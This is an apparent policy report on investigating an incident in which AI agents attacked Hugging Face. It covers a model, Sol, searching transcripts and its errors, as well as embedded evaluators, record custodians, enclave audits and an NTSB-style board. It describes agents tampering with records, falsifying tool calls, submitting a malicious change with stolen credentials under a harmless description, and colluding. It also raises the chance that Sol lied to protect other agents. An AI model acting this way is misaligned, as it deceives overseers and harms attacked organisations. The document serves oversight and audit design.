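Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and reading them all would have taken one person decades. At the highest limit OpenAI allowed, Sol could in principle read a billion tokens in two and a half minutes. The researchers had it search the full set of transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records. Sol's agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers did not have time to read much of what some searches produced.

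Sol made many mistakes:

- While drafting a chart, one AI analyst left out a large amount of data, and the researchers did not notice for some time.
- Another analyst invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- The early search that found the authors of only three out of 15 messages was incomplete. OpenAI later found six in the same transcripts.
- The first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. A later search, designed to find tampering, missed a case by the agent that had founded the message board.
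- A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and it suggested that Sol might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

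Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also think that without AI, an inquiry on this scale would have been impossible in the time available.

The researchers could not rule out that Sol, one of the models under investigation, had lied to them. Sol had already cooperated with other agents in ways it knew to be unwanted, and reading about their cooperation might have encouraged it to protect them. The researchers saw no specific case of lying but were not confident that they would have caught one. The possibility that Sol lied matters most for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, because that finding depends heavily on Sol's searches.

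A model from another developer would check Sol's findings. Suppose Sol flags 80 transcripts as falsified, the second model flags 60, and 48 appear on both lists. The second model has found 48 of Sol's 80, or 60%. If it is equally good at finding those Sol missed, its 60 transcripts are about 60% of the true total, which is therefore around 100. The two lists together contain 92, so both models missed about eight. The estimate will be too low if both models miss the same subtle cases, so people should also read a random sample of the transcripts that neither flagged.

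OpenAI would understandably object to sending its raw transcripts to a rival's servers. It could instead run another company's open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 during the attack.

### Evaluators who stay longer

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees while a model is in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, points out that these evaluators often saw a model only shortly before release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier.

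The terms developers offer METR have already changed somewhat from those it used to accept. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, then approved which non-public information it could disclose. The table compares three later arrangements.

| Arrangement | Access to raw records | Control over publication |
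|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied, with no direct search of its systems | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | "Employee-like" access to internal tools and systems | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

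Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. An evaluator with this kind of access may be able to search for records instead of requesting them. The researchers who visited OpenAI could perhaps have used it to run the simple search for the message board's address on their first day instead of waiting until their third visit. But employees can't see everything either. OpenAI's own researchers had no access to the withdrawn model that carried out most of the attack.

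The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect because Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank can't dismiss its examiner. A month before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff, no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, and ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. This is a good argument against treating METR as a regulator, but a weaker one against giving it access, because an evaluator with friends at the company can still find a missing transcript and Anthropic can't veto the report that discloses it.

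OpenAI's pilot is narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but that the programme appears much more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Neither project is an incident investigation, though Apollo's covers training and internal use, where an incident might begin.

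Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A developer may have a good reason to refuse to share a set of transcripts, but readers need to know that it refused. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors, but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz thinks it may still satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September.

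In the accord, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

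A duty to hire an auditor doesn't by itself entitle the auditor to read raw transcripts. An auditor could confirm that a developer has a policy of logging every run without checking whether any log is complete. The new control standards could prevent this by letting auditors choose runs from a numbered list and see each run's full transcript, along with the server logs that should match it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to make such differences visible. They range from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the second-lowest level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and describes the top two as not yet feasible. It also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between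 auditing and industry, and it calls for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

### Copies held by someone else

None of these arrangements stops a developer from deleting or altering records before the evaluators ask for them. A custodian could prevent this by holding encrypted copies of the records as well as their hashes. If a custodian had copied OpenAI's message board every day, investigators could have read messages from before the server switch on July 6 and checked whether anyone changed the board before July 20.

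Storage should not be a serious obstacle. Suppose the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched averaged 100,000 tokens each. At about four bytes a token, they would take up roughly 190 terabytes, or ten large hard drives. (The average is invented, and the real total could be several times larger.)

Giving copies of the records to a custodian creates another target for thieves. METR reports that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later systematically probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A store of every developer's transcripts might attract agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. Encrypting the copies and splitting the decryption key would limit the damage from a break-in, and using separate custodians for different developers would keep one break-in from exposing every developer's records.

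An investigator may also be able to test confidential material without seeing it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an audit of Google's Gemini by AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. The audit took place in an enclave, a protected part of a computer meant to hide its contents even from the machine's owner. Google and AVERI used hardware attestation to approve the software in advance. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model weights then went into the enclave. Neither organization saw the other's material, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

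An investigator could search transcripts in the same way. The enclave might report, for example, that 700 transcripts contain commands sent to Hugging Face, without releasing any of the text. The investigator could use that count to check whether a developer had handed over all the relevant transcripts, but someone would still have to read the reasoning around a command to learn why the agent sent it. Google also physically controlled the hardware the enclave ran on, which is the usual weakness of attestation.

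### An investigator with legal powers

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates airline crashes on its own authority. The airline must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and its maintenance records until the board takes custody of them or releases them. The board can compel testimony and documents, and it decides which questions to ask. It cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft type, since those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration.

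An AI investigator with similar powers could have demanded the data that METR and Redwood requested on August 3. It could also have examined the message boards from May, the agents' week inside OpenAI's systems after July 13, and the withdrawn model. None of this would have put its future access at risk, because it would not need OpenAI's invitation.

The NTSB lets the manufacturer and the airline help gather facts, because they know the aircraft best, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and writes the analysis itself. An AI board could similarly ask OpenAI's engineers to explain how the company stores transcripts, while the board's own staff decided what the transcripts showed. The engineers' explanation could still mislead the board, so it would need some staff who had built such systems.

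The analogy with air crash investigation is weaker on detection. Nobody can hide an airliner crash, but Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems and none of the organisations noticed. A public investigator would never hear of such a case unless the developer looked for it and reported it. Regulators also require airliners to carry recorders that meet detailed technical standards, whereas each AI developer keeps its logs in its own way. An AI board that opened tomorrow would have to work with these inconsistent logs, and some developers would have no logs to give it because they had left logging switched off.

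Slow investigations are another difficulty. The NTSB often takes a year or more to publish its final report, and Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days. The developer might have replaced the model three times before a final report appeared. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, and an AI board could do the same, giving the known facts then and leaving the cause for the final report.

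Governments may withhold evidence too. If an agent caused harm while working for the military, the official investigator might face pressure to disclose little. Jackson and Ford, who also criticize the present system, warn that government control has "all sorts of potential pitfalls". A custodian outside the government would help because officials could not secretly dispose of the only copy.

### Who decides what stays secret

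Developers have real reasons for secrecy. The July transcripts contain working attacks, stolen credentials and other people's data, and a rival could learn a good deal from the raw reasoning. Gomez and colleagues note that access to technical information improves an audit but increases the risk of a leak.

These reasons justify limiting what is published much more than limiting what investigators may read. The NTSB is again a model. Its investigators listen to the whole cockpit recording, but the law forbids them to release the audio, and the board publishes a transcript of the parts relevant to the crash. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI audits. Auditors would read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board and, in some cases, a regulator would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted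 version.

It also matters who makes the redactions. Under the terms of the July inquiry, the company under investigation made them, and it cited intellectual property as its reason for removing details of how its model was trained. That reason may have been legitimate, but nobody outside the inquiry can judge. For a serious incident, a regulator would be better placed to settle disputes over redactions, since it could see both the full and redacted versions and has less to lose from embarrassing passages. It could allow cuts that protect victims or conceal a working attack, and ask for stronger reasons for cuts that hide the cause of the incident.

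Until such a regulator exists, investigators could deposit a hash of their unredacted draft with a custodian before showing the draft to the company. The hash would reveal none of the company's secrets. If a court or regulator later obtained the draft, it could use the hash to confirm that the draft was the original, and then see what the company had removed.
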